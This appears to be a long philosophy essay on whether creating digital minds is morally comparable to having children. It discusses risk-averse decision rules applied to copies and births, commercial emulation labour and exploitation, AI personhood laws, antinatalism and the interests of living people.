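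The copies do well or badly together, so they also score −0.725 per life, or −725,000 in total. If the million births happened twice, the two totals would differ by only about 27,000 on average, so the worse one would average about 13,500 below the expected 4.5 million. The births' score is based on that worse total, which gives about +4.49 per life.

| | Expected value per life | Risk-weighted score per life | Chance that someone has a ruined life |
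|---|---|---|---|
| One life | +4.5 | −0.725 | 5% |
| A million copies with one fate | +4.5 | −0.725 | 5% |
| A million independent births, judged as a total | +4.5 | +4.49 | Almost 100% |

So one can consistently oppose the copies and accept the births, even though each life has the same prospects. This is the best argument that scale defeats the parity objection.

The verdict against the copies is close, however. If r(p) were p to the power of 1.8 instead of 2, they would score about +0.3 per life and pass. The choice of theory may matter less. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. If he is right, someone can refuse the copies because of the risk without giving up orthodox theory.

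The last column of the table reverses the ranking. The copies have a 5% chance of including a ruined life, while the births are practically certain to include at least one, so someone who wants to minimize that chance should prefer the copies. Even 14 independent births make a ruined life more likely than not. A person who opposes digital minds because even one ruined life is unacceptable therefore has a much stronger objection to births.

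### One birth or all of them?

A couple chooses whether to have a child, not whether a million births take place. On Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², that child scores −0.725, the same as each copy. If we judge one life at a time, the rule condemns both, and copying no longer makes the difference it seemed to make.

Perhaps parents should judge their family as a whole. If their children's fates are independent, four births score −0.19 in total and five score +0.69, so the couple should have at least five children or none. This is very strange advice, and they might not be able to follow it. Suppose they find out how each child's life goes before they decide on the next. Once they have four, nothing about those four is uncertain, so the fifth is a single gamble that scores −0.725, and they will refuse it. If they foresee this, they should refuse the fourth as well, and so on back to the first.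 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed worry about theories like Buchak's.

A couple could also consider what their child would add to the welfare of the whole world. If the world already contains many lives with uncertain prospects, one more independent life hardly changes how risky the total is. The child's life therefore adds close to its expected value of +4.5, and on this view the couple may have the child. But this reasoning offsets the risk to the child against how other people's lives turn out, and strangers' good luck does nothing for the child if its own life goes badly.

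Whether scale matters depends on the reason for caution. If makers and parents owe caution to the being they create, they should judge each life separately and hold births to the same standard as digital minds. Vance's argument against having children takes this approach, because he thinks parents must give each child a very high chance of a decent life. If caution is meant to stop the world from going terribly wrong, they should judge the total effect of the lives they create, and copying a mind is then much worse than having a child.

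Buchak's own view of fairness makes it harder to rely on totals. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues that the interests of worse-off people deserve more weight than those of better-off people. She imagines an impartial observer who does not know which person she will be. Suppose the observer has an equal chance of being any of the million children, and knows that about 950,000 will do well and about 50,000 will not. She still faces a 95% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −100, so with r(p) = p² she scores it at −0.725. She gives the copies the same score. The independence of the births doesn't help her, because she could still be one of the 50,000.

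Nebel reports in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism* that Buchak thinks this observer should have the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. In a talk at a philosophy conference, Buchak (2026) also argued for "a tight connection" between taking risks for another person and distributing benefits and burdens among people. Someone who accepts this connection cannot easily be cautious about the risk to a million copies while being indifferent to the 50,000 ruined lives among a million births.

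The risk-bearer's own attitude to risk is a poor guide to how cautious we should be when that being does not exist yet. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) lists following this attitude among the possible ways to choose for others. But *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* points out that our actions can affect both which people will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. The maker of a digital mind could go further and design it to welcome risk, which would make almost any risk look acceptable. Parents have less influence over their child's attitude to risk, but they can't consult the child beforehand either.

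### Shared risks among humans, independent risks among machines

So far I have treated births as fully independent, but a nuclear war or a famine could ruin millions of lives at once. Suppose that each child's total risk is still 5%, but c of it comes from a catastrophe that would ruin every life. For a very large number of births, the score per life is then 4.5 − 104.5 × c. If one percentage point of the risk is shared, the score is about +3.5 and the births still pass, but they fail once the shared part is above about 4.3 percentage points. The same formula applies to digital minds, so copies would pass if most of their risk came from their separate circumstances rather than their common design.

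The shared part of the risk may be large if we consider humanity's whole future, because a lasting tyranny or a ruined planet would affect everyone born after it. Longtermists give priority to ensuring a long and good future for humanity. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that, given such risks, their own values may favor ending the human species sooner if they are risk-averse. Few people would accept that, but anyone who uses a risk-averse rule about totals to oppose digital minds needs to explain why the same rule does not also count against continuing the human species.

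*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues that even significant risk aversion would not require us to hasten human extinction, because it might be better to reduce the risks directly. This seems right, but makers of digital minds can give a similar reply, since there are ways to make copying less risky.

A firm could use more designs. If it created 10,000 copies of each of a hundred designs, and each design's outcome were independent of the others, the score would rise from −0.725 to about +3.2 per life. The chance that at least one design had ruined lives would also rise, from 5% to over 99%. A firm should therefore diversify if it cares about the total, but not if it wants to avoid any ruined lives.

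A firm could also create a single mind, find out how its life goes and make the other 999,999 only if that life is good. If the copies would share its fate, the plan has a 95% chance of +10 million and a 5% chance of −100. Its expected value is about +9.5 per planned life, about twice that of the births. Parents cannot do this, because one child's happy life is weak evidence about the next child's. The shared fate that makes copying dangerous also makes it possible to test a life before repeating it. However, the first mind still has to take the risk, and the plan requires a way to tell whether a digital mind's life is good, which nobody has at present.

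### Which arguments does scale help?

On a suffering-focused view that is not also risk-averse, the number of lives created affects how much harm is done but not whether creating them is wrong. Suppose that the +10 in the example is pure happiness, the −100 is pure suffering, and each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness. The expected value of a life is then 9.5 − 5w, so creating it is wrong if w is above 1.9 but not if w is below 1.9. Creating a million lives multiplies this value by a million but cannot change its sign, whether or not their fates are independent. If w is above 1.9, a firm that creates a million such lives does far more harm than a couple who have one child, but the couple act wrongly too.

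A risk-averse argument does better if it is about total suffering. It can then condemn copying one mind a million times but accept a million births, as long as the copies share most of their risk and the children do not. Metzinger could use this to support his claim that artificial consciousness threatens a "dramatic" increase in suffering. The claim could matter even if machines suffer no more than humans on average, because he could say that machines are much more likely to suffer in large numbers together.

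Scale does not distinguish copying from having children in a risk-averse argument about what we owe to each individual, because each copy and each child has the same 95% chance of a good life. Nor does it do so in an argument that gives extra weight to the worst off, because a million births are almost certain to produce tens of thousands of people who are very badly off. Both arguments condemn births as much as copying, unless the odds for children are better.

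### What this means for a single digital child

None of the reasons for worrying about copies applies directly to a single digital child that nobody copies. If it has the same prospects as an ordinary child, it gets the same score on every rule discussed here. Both score −0.725 when judged alone and close to +4.5 as additions to a large and uncertain world. An opponent who thinks the digital child's prospects are worse, or harder to know, may still have a good objection, but it concerns those prospects rather than scale.

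However, the condition that nobody copies the child is demanding. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone steals the file and runs a million copies, all of which share the original's fate. The expected value of creating the child rises to about +45,000, because the copies would probably have good lives. But on Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the score falls from −0.725 to about −99,000. A cautious person who would accept an ordinary child with the same prospects could therefore refuse to create the digital one until its makers could very reliably prevent copying.

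## Commercial creation and use

Unlike a thief who copies a digital child, the owner of a digital worker copies it to sell its labour. Emma, the brain emulation that Bradley and Saad imagine, is the most detailed example of such a worker. Greed alone doesn't explain whatever is wrong with creating her, because OpenMind, the company that makes her, is technically a non-profit, and its staff sincerely hope that emulations will end wage labour and help people live longer.

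### How Emma differs from a child

Bradley and Saad list six features of Emma's creation that many human births lack:

- OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, and does not plan to love her or to promote her happiness for her sake.
- It can foresee that it will harm her, and that the harms will not be mainly for her benefit.
- These harms dwarf those in a typical human life, because they continue through many millennia of processing.
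- To get one version of her with acceptable goals, it may have to create and destroy many others.
- A company has no welfare, so creating her is not good for OpenMind in the way that raising children is good for many people.
- Respect for autonomy does not protect its choice, because Emma endangers humanity, and guarding against that danger would mean restricting her own freedom to create others.

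Since these features do not apply to typical births, less typical births are a better test of the list.

Many parents have had children for their own purposes. Farming families have wanted help with the harvest, and where there are no pensions, people still have children partly so that someone will look after them in old age. Few people think these parents wrong a child just by having it. Their motive is a reason to worry that they may overwork the child, but many parents who wanted help on the farm have come to love their children.

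Parents also foresee harm to their child, who will fall ill, lose people it loves and eventually die. But they don't inflict most of this harm themselves, and when they do hurt a child, as with a vaccination, it is usually for the child's good. OpenMind inflicts the harms itself and does so for other people's good, which is probably the most important difference on the list.

The size of the harms depends on whether Emma is one person or many, though no parent has done anything comparable in either case. One stage of her training lasts about ten million subjective years (years as she would experience them), or 125,000 lives of 80 years. But her work gets much worse if she runs for more than a century without a reset, so OpenMind keeps returning her to earlier states. If each reset ends one person and starts another, no single Emma suffers for much longer than a human lifetime, and OpenMind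 has destroyed a great many people. If she survives the resets, they destroy nobody, but she suffers for far longer than any human could. Bradley and Saad allow that a person might survive having her memory erased, though they add that OpenMind also deletes whole copies.

Fertility clinics do create embryos and discard some. Most people who accept this think that an embryo a few days old cannot feel anything, whereas many of the discarded Emmas were conscious. Someone who thinks that embryos are persons would have to object to the clinic as well. OpenMind could store its unwanted versions instead of deleting them, but Bradley and Saad point out that it would then be creating still more Emmas, and that someone might delete the backups later.

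The points about welfare and autonomy concern companies that make dangerous minds, and would not apply to a person who wanted to raise a harmless digital child.

### Surrogacy and slavery

Some human births already involve commerce. In California, a couple can pay a surrogate to carry their child, and they will probably also pay a clinic, an agency and a lawyer. Some critics think paid surrogacy exploits poor women or treats babies as goods, and many countries forbid it. Where surrogacy is legal, the child goes home with people who want it, and nobody may sell it afterwards. A company could build a digital child for a couple on similar terms, and the company's fee would not make the child's life any worse. Who controls the child afterwards, and for what purpose, matters much more for the child.

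Slavery is a closer comparison. Under a Virginia law of 1662, the child of an enslaved woman was a slave from birth. Slaveholders could sell these children. They profited from the births, encouraged them and sometimes forced them. Abolitionists concluded that slavery had to end, not that enslaved women had done wrong by giving birth. After abolition, women in the same families went on having children, who were born free.

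This suggests that the objection to selling digital minds is an objection to owning them, which the law could prohibit. Creating a digital mind would then no longer mean creating a slave.

A slaveholder who arranged a birth to get another slave did something wrong, even though the enslaved mother did not. A firm that creates digital workers for sale is in the slaveholder's position, and nobody involved is in the mother's. The firm can also wait for better laws. If people had stopped having children until every country abolished slavery, humanity would have died out, but a firm that waits loses only money and whatever good its digital workers would have done. It can therefore be wrong to create digital minds for sale under present laws but permissible under better ones.

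### The charge of exploitation

Bradley and Saad also accuse OpenMind of exploiting Emma. Other people sell or rent her labour, nobody pays her for it, and she never freely agreed to this. Even if she were happy to file taxes all day, that would not be consent, because the company shaped her attitudes.

OpenMind could try to answer the charge of exploitation by paying Emma. Bradley and Saad think paying her would be better than not paying her, but that the pay would probably not be fair. Even if the company opened a bank account for her and deposited the market rate for every hour she worked, she would still have had no proper chance to look for another job, and she could not easily get at the money. They compare her with slaves and prisoners, who can be paid something and still be exploited.

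Much of this is true of children too. A girl who feeds the hens on her parents' farm has no wage or contract, and her parents have shaped her attitude to work. But she gets food, a home and an education, her parents are supposed to use their power for her benefit, and she can leave when she grows up. If she could never leave, we would call it exploitation however kindly they treated her. A digital worker needs a similar way out, which the law could provide by giving it the right to resign and a means of supporting itself afterwards.

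Copying would make it hard for a digital worker to support itself. In a note, Bradley and Saad mention a worry, which they trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, that firms would copy emulations until their wages fell to subsistence. Suppose a digital clerk costs $1 an hour to run and its work sells for $20. Each copy makes its owner $19 an hour, so owners keep copying until competition lowers the price of the work to little more than $1. A clerk who resigned would have to compete with all those copies and could barely earn enough to cover its running costs. Freeing digital workers would therefore not protect them unless the law also limited copying or guaranteed them an income.

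### A life she would not otherwise have had

Without appealing to wages, OpenMind could argue that Emma's life is good on balance and that the realistic alternative was never to create her. If so, it is hard to see how she can complain about a decision without which she would not exist. Philosophers call this puzzle the non-identity problem, which first arose in discussions of human births.

Gregory Kavka gave a human version of the case in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). A slaveholder offers a couple who do not want children $50,000 to produce a child who will be his slave. They accept because they want a yacht. The child's life will be hard but worth living, and the child would not exist without the deal. Most people think that the couple do something terrible. Anyone who thinks the same of a firm that sells digital workers is judging it as she would judge human parents, and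 she need not condemn parents who keep their child and look after it.

One mistake in the defence is to treat creating someone and mistreating her as a single choice. Suppose Emma's life is worth +5 to her if OpenMind uses her as planned and would be worth +20 if it treated her well. Before she exists, the plan leaves nobody worse off, because the alternative is that she never exists. Once she exists, OpenMind could treat her well, so the plan leaves her 15 units worse off. Even if OpenMind would not have created her on any other terms, that does not justify using her as planned. Similarly, a man who saves a drowning swimmer may not make her work for him for life, even if he saved her only because he wanted a servant.

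Bradley and Saad instead reply that benefits do not usually cancel wrongs. They quote an example from Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he could not justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that he had earlier supported her large pay rise. Likewise, they say OpenMind could not make up for brainwashing Emma by letting her play a computer game for a few virtual years.

Someone might object that existence is a special kind of benefit, since Schwitzgebel's colleague would have existed without his help. In an example from the philosopher James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. So an act can violate someone's rights without leaving him worse off. A digital worker could likewise say that its owner violated its right not to be property, even though it would not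 otherwise have existed. An ordinary child has no similar complaint about being born, unless it has a right never to suffer.

Even if the defence excuses how OpenMind treats the Emmas who go on to have good lives, it doesn't excuse how OpenMind treated the many early versions that were confused or distressed and then deleted. As Bradley and Saad put it, you cannot make up for stealing from one person by giving a generous gift to a stranger.

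Finally, they reply that a firm could fill its workers' lives with pleasure to make up for the harm, but they doubt that many firms would in practice. They compare this to free-range meat, which costs more because the animal had a decent life. Many shoppers buy something cheaper instead.

None of these replies counts against ordinary births, because they all concern how makers treat a mind or what kind of life they plan for it. For the same reason, they do not count against creating a digital mind whose makers plan a good life for it and treat it well.

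### What the market rewards

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that whoever owns an AI system gains from designing it to produce as much as possible. They compare this with breeding chickens to reach full size in about seven weeks. The breeders didn't set out to make chickens suffer, but a healthier, slower-growing bird would have earned them less. If most shoppers buy the cheaper meat, commerce probably makes bad digital lives more likely too.

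Metzinger thinks suffering could become profitable, and that firms will want to create it as soon as it helps AI systems learn faster. A mechanism might speed up learning if it reliably motivated the system, if the system could not switch it off, and if it worked across many kinds of task at once. In people, pain and shame have all three features. If two firms train digital clerks and one finds that clerks who dread mistakes are ready in three weeks instead of four, its rival has to copy the method or accept higher costs. Metzinger quotes Agarwal and Edelman's observation that more effective technologies displace less effective ones even when they have serious ethical flaws.

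This is a warning about what could happen, and it applies only if suffering speeds up learning. Nobody has shown that it does, or that low scores hurt the systems developers train today. If engineers found another signal that worked just as well, they would have no commercial reason to add suffering.

Firms also have reasons to hide suffering. Bradley and Saad note that OpenMind has an incentive to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, which is easier than preventing her from suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to feel some pressure to train systems to deny that they are sentient or to say that they like to serve. JD Supra's *When Science Fiction Becomes Enterprise Risk* warns companies that, if people came to see AI systems as beings with moral claims, "trillions of dollars of AI assets" could be stranded. That estimate is speculative, but a company that believed it would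 be reluctant to investigate whether its products suffered.

Other commercial pressures point the other way. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong demand for AI companions that seem to have feelings, and people might not want one that seemed miserable. Shiller thinks firms may make AI labour look more mechanical if consumers dislike the idea of digital persons. That would make any suffering easier to overlook, but it might also encourage firms to use specialised tools that have little personality or agency.

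Not everyone who creates a digital mind will do it for money. Some experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* expect people to create them out of curiosity, as experiments, or just to have done it. These motives can also be bad for the mind, since a researcher curious about pain might treat a digital mind worse than a firm that wants a productive clerk would.

A firm may also argue that if it holds back, a less scrupulous rival will create digital minds first and treat them worse. Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning is self-fulfilling, since the race exists partly because each company expects the others to join. Prospective parents can hardly make this argument, because no one else will have their child if they don't.

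### Legal protection in 2026

The law limits what parents can do with a child, whatever their reasons for having one. In most countries, a father who had a son because he wanted a farmhand must still send the boy to school and may not sell him. A digital worker would have no comparable protection. Metzinger wrote in 2021 that future self-conscious machines had no political representation in any country, and as of October 2026 no law anywhere appears to protect a digital mind for its own sake.

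Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed theirs between 2022 and 2024. Rost complains that none of these measures has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the science. Tennessee enacted a similar law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. It excludes artificial intelligence, software programs and "any type of machine" from the definition of a "person". James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator proposed another in September.

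The sponsors of these laws often want to stop companies from blaming their software for harm. The Kentucky proposal, for example, would prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. This is a sensible aim, and it doesn't require leaving digital minds unprotected. Torturing a dog is a crime even though a dog is not a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* mentions AI welfare laws as one way to recognize moral status.

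Some bills would make such welfare laws harder to pass. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, and Missouri's *HB 1746* would do so for all purposes under state law. Courts in either state would then struggle to protect a digital mind on the ground that it suffers, however good the evidence.

Legal personhood doesn't currently depend on sentience, since companies are legal persons and feel nothing. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, also have statutes suggesting that embryos are people. In those states, a frozen embryo may have a legal status that an emulation of an adult volunteer could not get. Someone who thinks that only sentient beings can have a moral claim against their makers should find this backwards.

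These laws may be hard to change. In the survey in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, only about a third of participants would grant personhood and legal standing to sentient AI in at least some cases, even assuming it existed, the lowest share for any group they were asked about. A country that protected digital minds might also lose business to one that didn't, a risk that MacAskill and Moorhouse raise about ethical restrictions in general.

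The lack of legal protection matters even for a digital child that nobody means to sell. Suppose a woman creates one at home and brings it up lovingly. Legally, it would be a file she owned. If she went bankrupt, a court could order its sale to pay her creditors, and the buyer could copy it and put it to work. No court could order the sale of an ordinary child. Until the law changes, even a loving parent cannot fully protect a digital child from being sold and used commercially, which is a reason not to create one yet.

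## Interests that already exist

If the woman who wants a digital child waits for better laws, that child loses nothing, because it does not exist yet. Waiting to have human children seems to do more harm, because people now alive would lose a great deal if nobody had them. Assuming that no digital minds exist yet, none would be deprived of anything if nobody created them. An opponent of digital minds can therefore say that she permits births for the sake of people who already exist, and that there are no existing digital minds to give her a similar reason to permit the creation of more.

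A child who is never conceived loses nothing, just as a digital mind that is never created loses nothing. The people who lose are the would-be parents and everyone else who would have depended on the child, so the fair comparison is with the living people who would lose something if nobody created digital minds. Existing interests distinguish the two cases only if living people have much stronger interests in births than in digital minds.

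### Parenthood and control of one's body

The interest in becoming a parent is so strong that people who want children and cannot have them often grieve for years. People also have a separate interest in controlling their own bodies, which a woman has just as much if she wants no children.

Even Benatar takes the right to reproductive freedom seriously. *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity's Cosmic Significance* (Lo Sapio, 2024) quotes a passage in which he welcomes it as a corrective to a long history of unwarranted interference. But he also thinks that countries that recognize this right protect it too much, since they never interfere, even when the children suffer.

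Control of one's body is a reason against forcing people not to have children, but it gives little reason to think that having them is permissible. A woman who decides on ethical grounds not to conceive keeps full control of her body. An argument from existing interests that births are permissible, and not just wrong to prevent, therefore has to rely more on the wish to be a parent. Adoption can satisfy part of that wish, but there are far fewer children to adopt than people who want one.

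### The last generation

If nobody had a child after today, the youngest people would turn 65 in 2091. There would be nobody younger to nurse them, grow their food or repair the power lines. Savings would not help much, because they are useful only if somebody is able and willing to work for the money.

Lo Sapio calls this a paradox. If everyone accepted antinatalism, they would prevent suffering in possible people by causing it in actual ones. He considers the reply that possible people could far outnumber the living, so more suffering would be prevented than caused. He answers with an analogy in which Luigi advises Roberto not to start a relationship with Sara because it will end in pain, as many relationships do. Roberto can reasonably answer that he would miss out on the happiness of being with her. Lo Sapio concludes that potential suffering cannot outweigh the real suffering caused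 by avoiding it.

This conclusion is too strong. Roberto risks his own pain for his own happiness, whereas parents create somebody else who will bear the pain. Harm also doesn't matter less because its victims don't exist yet. A man who buries waste that will poison a village in a hundred years can't excuse himself by saying that the villagers are only potential people. The hardship of the last generation is a serious reason in favor of some births, but we still have to weigh it against the suffering of the people who would be born.

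Machines might weaken this reason. If non-sentient robots could do the nursing and farming, the last generation would be lonely but would still have care and food.

### The survival of humanity

If people stopped having children, those already alive might suffer worse than loneliness. In a lecture on what he calls the afterlife, the philosopher Scheffler (2024) discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans are infertile and nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone can still live out a normal lifespan, yet James describes people as listless and depressed. They lose interest even in sex, and the British government opens porn shops to revive it.

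Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. His "afterlife conjecture" is that without this prospect, people would lose confidence in the value of many of the things they do. He finds this broadly plausible. Some projects would obviously lose their point, such as cancer research that may take fifty years to produce a treatment. A novelist would have no later readers, and someone who kept up a tradition would know it was about to end. Scheffler suspects that even music or a good meal might satisfy people less, because we may think of a human life as one stage in a longer history.

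He concludes that we are less selfish than we might expect, because in some respects the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. Everybody now alive will die fairly soon, and no government treats that as an emergency, but the people in the novel treat the absence of future generations as a catastrophe.

The novel is weak evidence for that comparison. In James's world, everyone alive is going to die and nobody will replace them, so the despair could be a reaction to both facts together. People in an infertile world might also find enough to do, such as looking after their friends, who would need them more than ever. But Scheffler can show that the living have an interest in future births without using the comparison. He only needs it to be true that many of them would find their work pointless if there were no future births, which seems likely, although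 he admits that it is speculation.

Humanity's survival might also matter apart from its benefits to people already alive. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring it. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, or has "final value", and sustaining it is the right response to that value.

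Someone who opposes digital minds should prefer the second reason, because it concerns humanity in particular. If we ought to maximize happy lives, happy digital lives count too, and there could be a great many of them. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Frick with philosophers who emphasize conserving valuable things that already exist. On such a view, we would keep an old forest even if a plantation could hold more trees.

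Not everyone thinks that extinction would be a loss of this kind. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes further-loss, equivalence and pro-extinctionist views. On an equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. A voluntary end to births would then be bad because the last people would suffer neglect and despair, and humanity's disappearance would not make it worse.

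### A life worth starting and a life worth continuing

Antinatalists appeal to the interests of the living to explain why they do not want everyone dead. In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar sets a higher standard for a life worth starting than for a life worth continuing. Living people usually have an interest in going on living, so death would be better for them only if the harms in their lives were severe enough to defeat that interest. Someone who does not exist has no interest in coming into existence, so Benatar thinks any harm at all is decisive against creating them. He compares this to a film that is bad enough to make you wish you had stayed at home, but not bad enough to make you walk out.

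A simple model shows how much the standard for continuing a life can differ from the standard for starting one. Suppose that the rest of a woman's life will contain *h* units of happiness and *s* units of suffering, and that her interest in going on living has a weight of *i*. Her life is worth continuing if *h* + *i* is greater than *s*. If *h* is 40, *s* is 50 and *i* is 30, her life is worth continuing, because 70 is greater than 50. For a person who has not been conceived, *i* is zero. Under Benatar's asymmetry, *h* also gives no advantage over never existing, so any suffering counts decisively against starting the life.

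Benatar has a further argument against having children, based on the same interest. Death will eventually frustrate that interest, so anyone who has a child creates someone who will suffer that loss.

Benatar thinks this interest begins with sentience, which he places at around 28 to 30 weeks of pregnancy. He considers abortion before then morally required, though he does not think the law should require it. After that, the fetus's interest in living, however rudimentary, has some weight. If he is right, it could be wrong both to create a digital mind and to delete one that already exists.

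### Efilism

Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, is the view that all sentient life should end. It grew out of YouTube videos by a man who calls himself Inmendham. Efilists tend to reason as negative utilitarians, who hold that morality's only aim is to reduce suffering. In the model above, they would set both *h* and *i* to zero for everyone, including the living. Any future suffering would then be a reason to end a life painlessly, and the two standards would be the same. Efilists and their critics often argue about an imaginary red button that would end all life instantly.

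Patricia MacCormack, who wants humans to die out and leave the earth to other animals, has called Benatar an "efilist philosopher". The label does not fit, because Benatar gives weight to a living being's interest in staying alive and considers it hubris for humans, given their record, to appoint themselves relievers of the world's suffering.

Julio Cabrera, another philosopher who opposes having children, raises a harder objection. If even the best lives are very bad, as Benatar claims, people may have reason to end them. Benatar's answer depends on death being bad for the one who dies. Epicurus held that it is not, because the dead no longer exist. Anyone who agrees with Epicurus has to set *i* to zero, and a life in which suffering exceeds happiness is then not worth continuing.

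Häyry tested the limits of Benatar's view with a case in which the last human being, a dying woman, lives with the last guinea pig, Marzipan. Marzipan is healthy but will be miserable once nobody is left to care for her. Häyry expected Benatar to approve of the woman killing Marzipan painlessly. Benatar replied that he would if Marzipan were already suffering unspeakably, but that killing her is harder to justify when she still has a significant period of normal life ahead.

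His hesitation is consistent with his view. He has never said that killing is always wrong, only that a being's interest in living counts against killing it. If Marzipan's misery will last long enough to outweigh that interest and her remaining good weeks, he should accept that killing her now is right, since nobody will be there to do it later. That judgment about one guinea pig does not commit him to killing people who want to live.

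Other antinatalists can more easily oppose births without endorsing the death of people who already exist. Someone who objects to births because the child cannot consent has an even stronger objection to killing an adult who refuses. Someone who objects because the child might have a terrible life need not think that her own life is bad. The distinction is harder to defend for an antinatalist who counts only suffering, because she can oppose pressing the red button only by saying that no such button exists and that any real attempt would cause terror and probably fail.

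An opponent of digital minds who counts only suffering has the same problem when she defends births. On her view, people's wish to have children, or to see humanity survive, matters only as far as frustrating it makes them suffer, and she must weigh that suffering against all the suffering of the people they would create. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen takes arguments for human extinction seriously, including those based on negative utilitarianism, but still concludes that it would be very bad.

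### Does a benefit to others justify a birth?

A birth might be justified by its benefits to people who already exist. Arguments like Shiffrin's seem to rule this out, because they allow serious harm without consent only when it spares the person harmed a greater harm. For example, a rescuer may not break a passer-by's arm to save a drowning woman. If a child is like the passer-by, neither its parents' happiness nor an old man's need for a nurse can justify having it.

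Lo Sapio himself condemns births that serve only selfish interests, whether those of the parents, grandparents, friends or the nation. He permits some births to avert extinction, provided that people change how they live so that future lives do not get worse, and that parents raise their children to do the same. He thinks this is worth the gamble because humanity might have some unknown cosmic significance, which would make its disappearance a great loss. But that significance would come from our being conscious and able to ask questions about the universe. A digital mind could do that too, so the gamble gives no reason to prefer having children to creating digital minds.

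One could relax Shiffrin's principle to allow harming someone without consent when this prevents a disaster for others. Many people already accept this about conscription in a war of defense. Having children might then be permissible to prevent the misery of a last generation. But the relaxed principle would also permit creating digital minds if that were the only way to prevent a comparable disaster. Anyone who opposes digital minds because they can't consent to being created must therefore either give up this defense of having children or accept that creating digital minds would be permissible in such a case.

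The disanalogy works better with arguments that already allow for strong opposing reasons, such as Metzinger's, because preventing the collapse of society is as good a reason as anyone is likely to find.

### How many births do these interests support?

People could avoid having a large last generation without keeping the population at its present size. If today's young adults number 2 billion and each later generation is half as large as the one before it, the later generations would have 1 billion people, then 500 million, and so on, for a total of about 2 billion. After 31 generations, or roughly 900 years, only one or two people would be left. At replacement level, the same 31 generations would contain 62 billion people.

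Each generation would have a working-age generation only half its size to support it in old age, and only a handful of people at the very end would have no carers. This would require creating about one new life for each person now young who avoids an old age without carers, and an antinatalist could reasonably think that is too many.

The other interests have limits too. One or two children give most parents what they want from parenthood, and humanity could survive just as well with a few hundred million people as with 8 billion.

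These births also only postpone a loss, because humans will not exist forever and some generation will be the last. In *Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?*, a review of Scheffler's book, Mark Johnston raises the comparison with a fraud in which early investors do well only because later ones join. Each generation protects itself by creating people who will need successors too. The comparison is not entirely fair, because later generations, unlike the later investors, may get long and happy lives out of the arrangement. Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favor an earlier end, which would leave our descendants with a painful conflict between the two kinds of reasons.

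### What people want from digital minds

Some living people also have an interest in digital minds. A couple who cannot have a baby might want a digital child instead, though so far few people seem to want one.

A dying man may want engineers to copy his brain into a computer to go on living. If the emulation would really be him, a ban on digital minds would deprive him of his life, which is a greater loss than missing parenthood. The right standard might then be whether his life is worth continuing, not whether a new one is worth starting. If the emulation would be somebody else with his memories, he dies anyway, and the engineers have created a new person to comfort him. It is very hard to know which is true, so his interest in uploading is strong but may rest on a mistake.

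Hopes for medical cures are a weaker reason to create digital sentience. Sick people need a machine that can find a cure, whether or not it feels anything. Their interest in a cure would be an interest in sentient machines only if finding the cure required sentience.

Digital minds might even serve the interest Scheffler describes. Suppose the infertile people in James's novel could create digital children, teach them history and music, and leave them the libraries. A violin teacher might well feel that her work had a point again. This would not settle whether humanity had survived. According to *‘Humanity’*, few people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all living humans, and it looks more like a corporate entity independent of its parts. If so, humanity might be able to include digital members. But people can still have babies, so for now nobody needs digital minds for this purpose.

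### Digital minds that may already exist

If some AI systems are already sentient, then some digital beings already have interests. Mogensen thinks that current language models probably lack the relevant emotions. But he also argues that a being might have desires, and so could be benefited or harmed, without being conscious. He thinks there is a real possibility that AI systems that matter morally will exist before any AI is wise enough to tell us which ones they are.

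An existing digital mind's interest in continuing to exist would be a reason to keep it running, not to create more digital minds. Its need for others of its kind would be more like the needs of the last human generation. A digital child who grew up among humans might long for a companion built the same way, and a strict ban on creating digital minds would mean there could never be another. But it might not need younger carers, since software does not grow frail with age. For the same reason, digital minds could sustain a society with few or no births.

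### The cost of enforcing each restriction

A government that wanted to stop births would have to control what people do with their bodies. China's one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, allowed most couples at least one child, but officials still forced women to have abortions and sterilizations. During the Emergency of the mid-1970s, India sterilized millions of people, many of them under pressure. A complete ban would require much more coercion than either country used.

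A government that wanted to stop digital minds could begin with laboratories and firms. Training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide, and inspectors can visit a data center without intruding on anyone's body. A ban would still probably forbid many useful machines that feel nothing, because nobody can reliably tell which systems are sentient. If a digital mind could one day run on a home computer, regulators might have to search people's private files. And a ban on uploading would limit what dying people may do with their own brains. But these harms seem much smaller than those of policing pregnancy.

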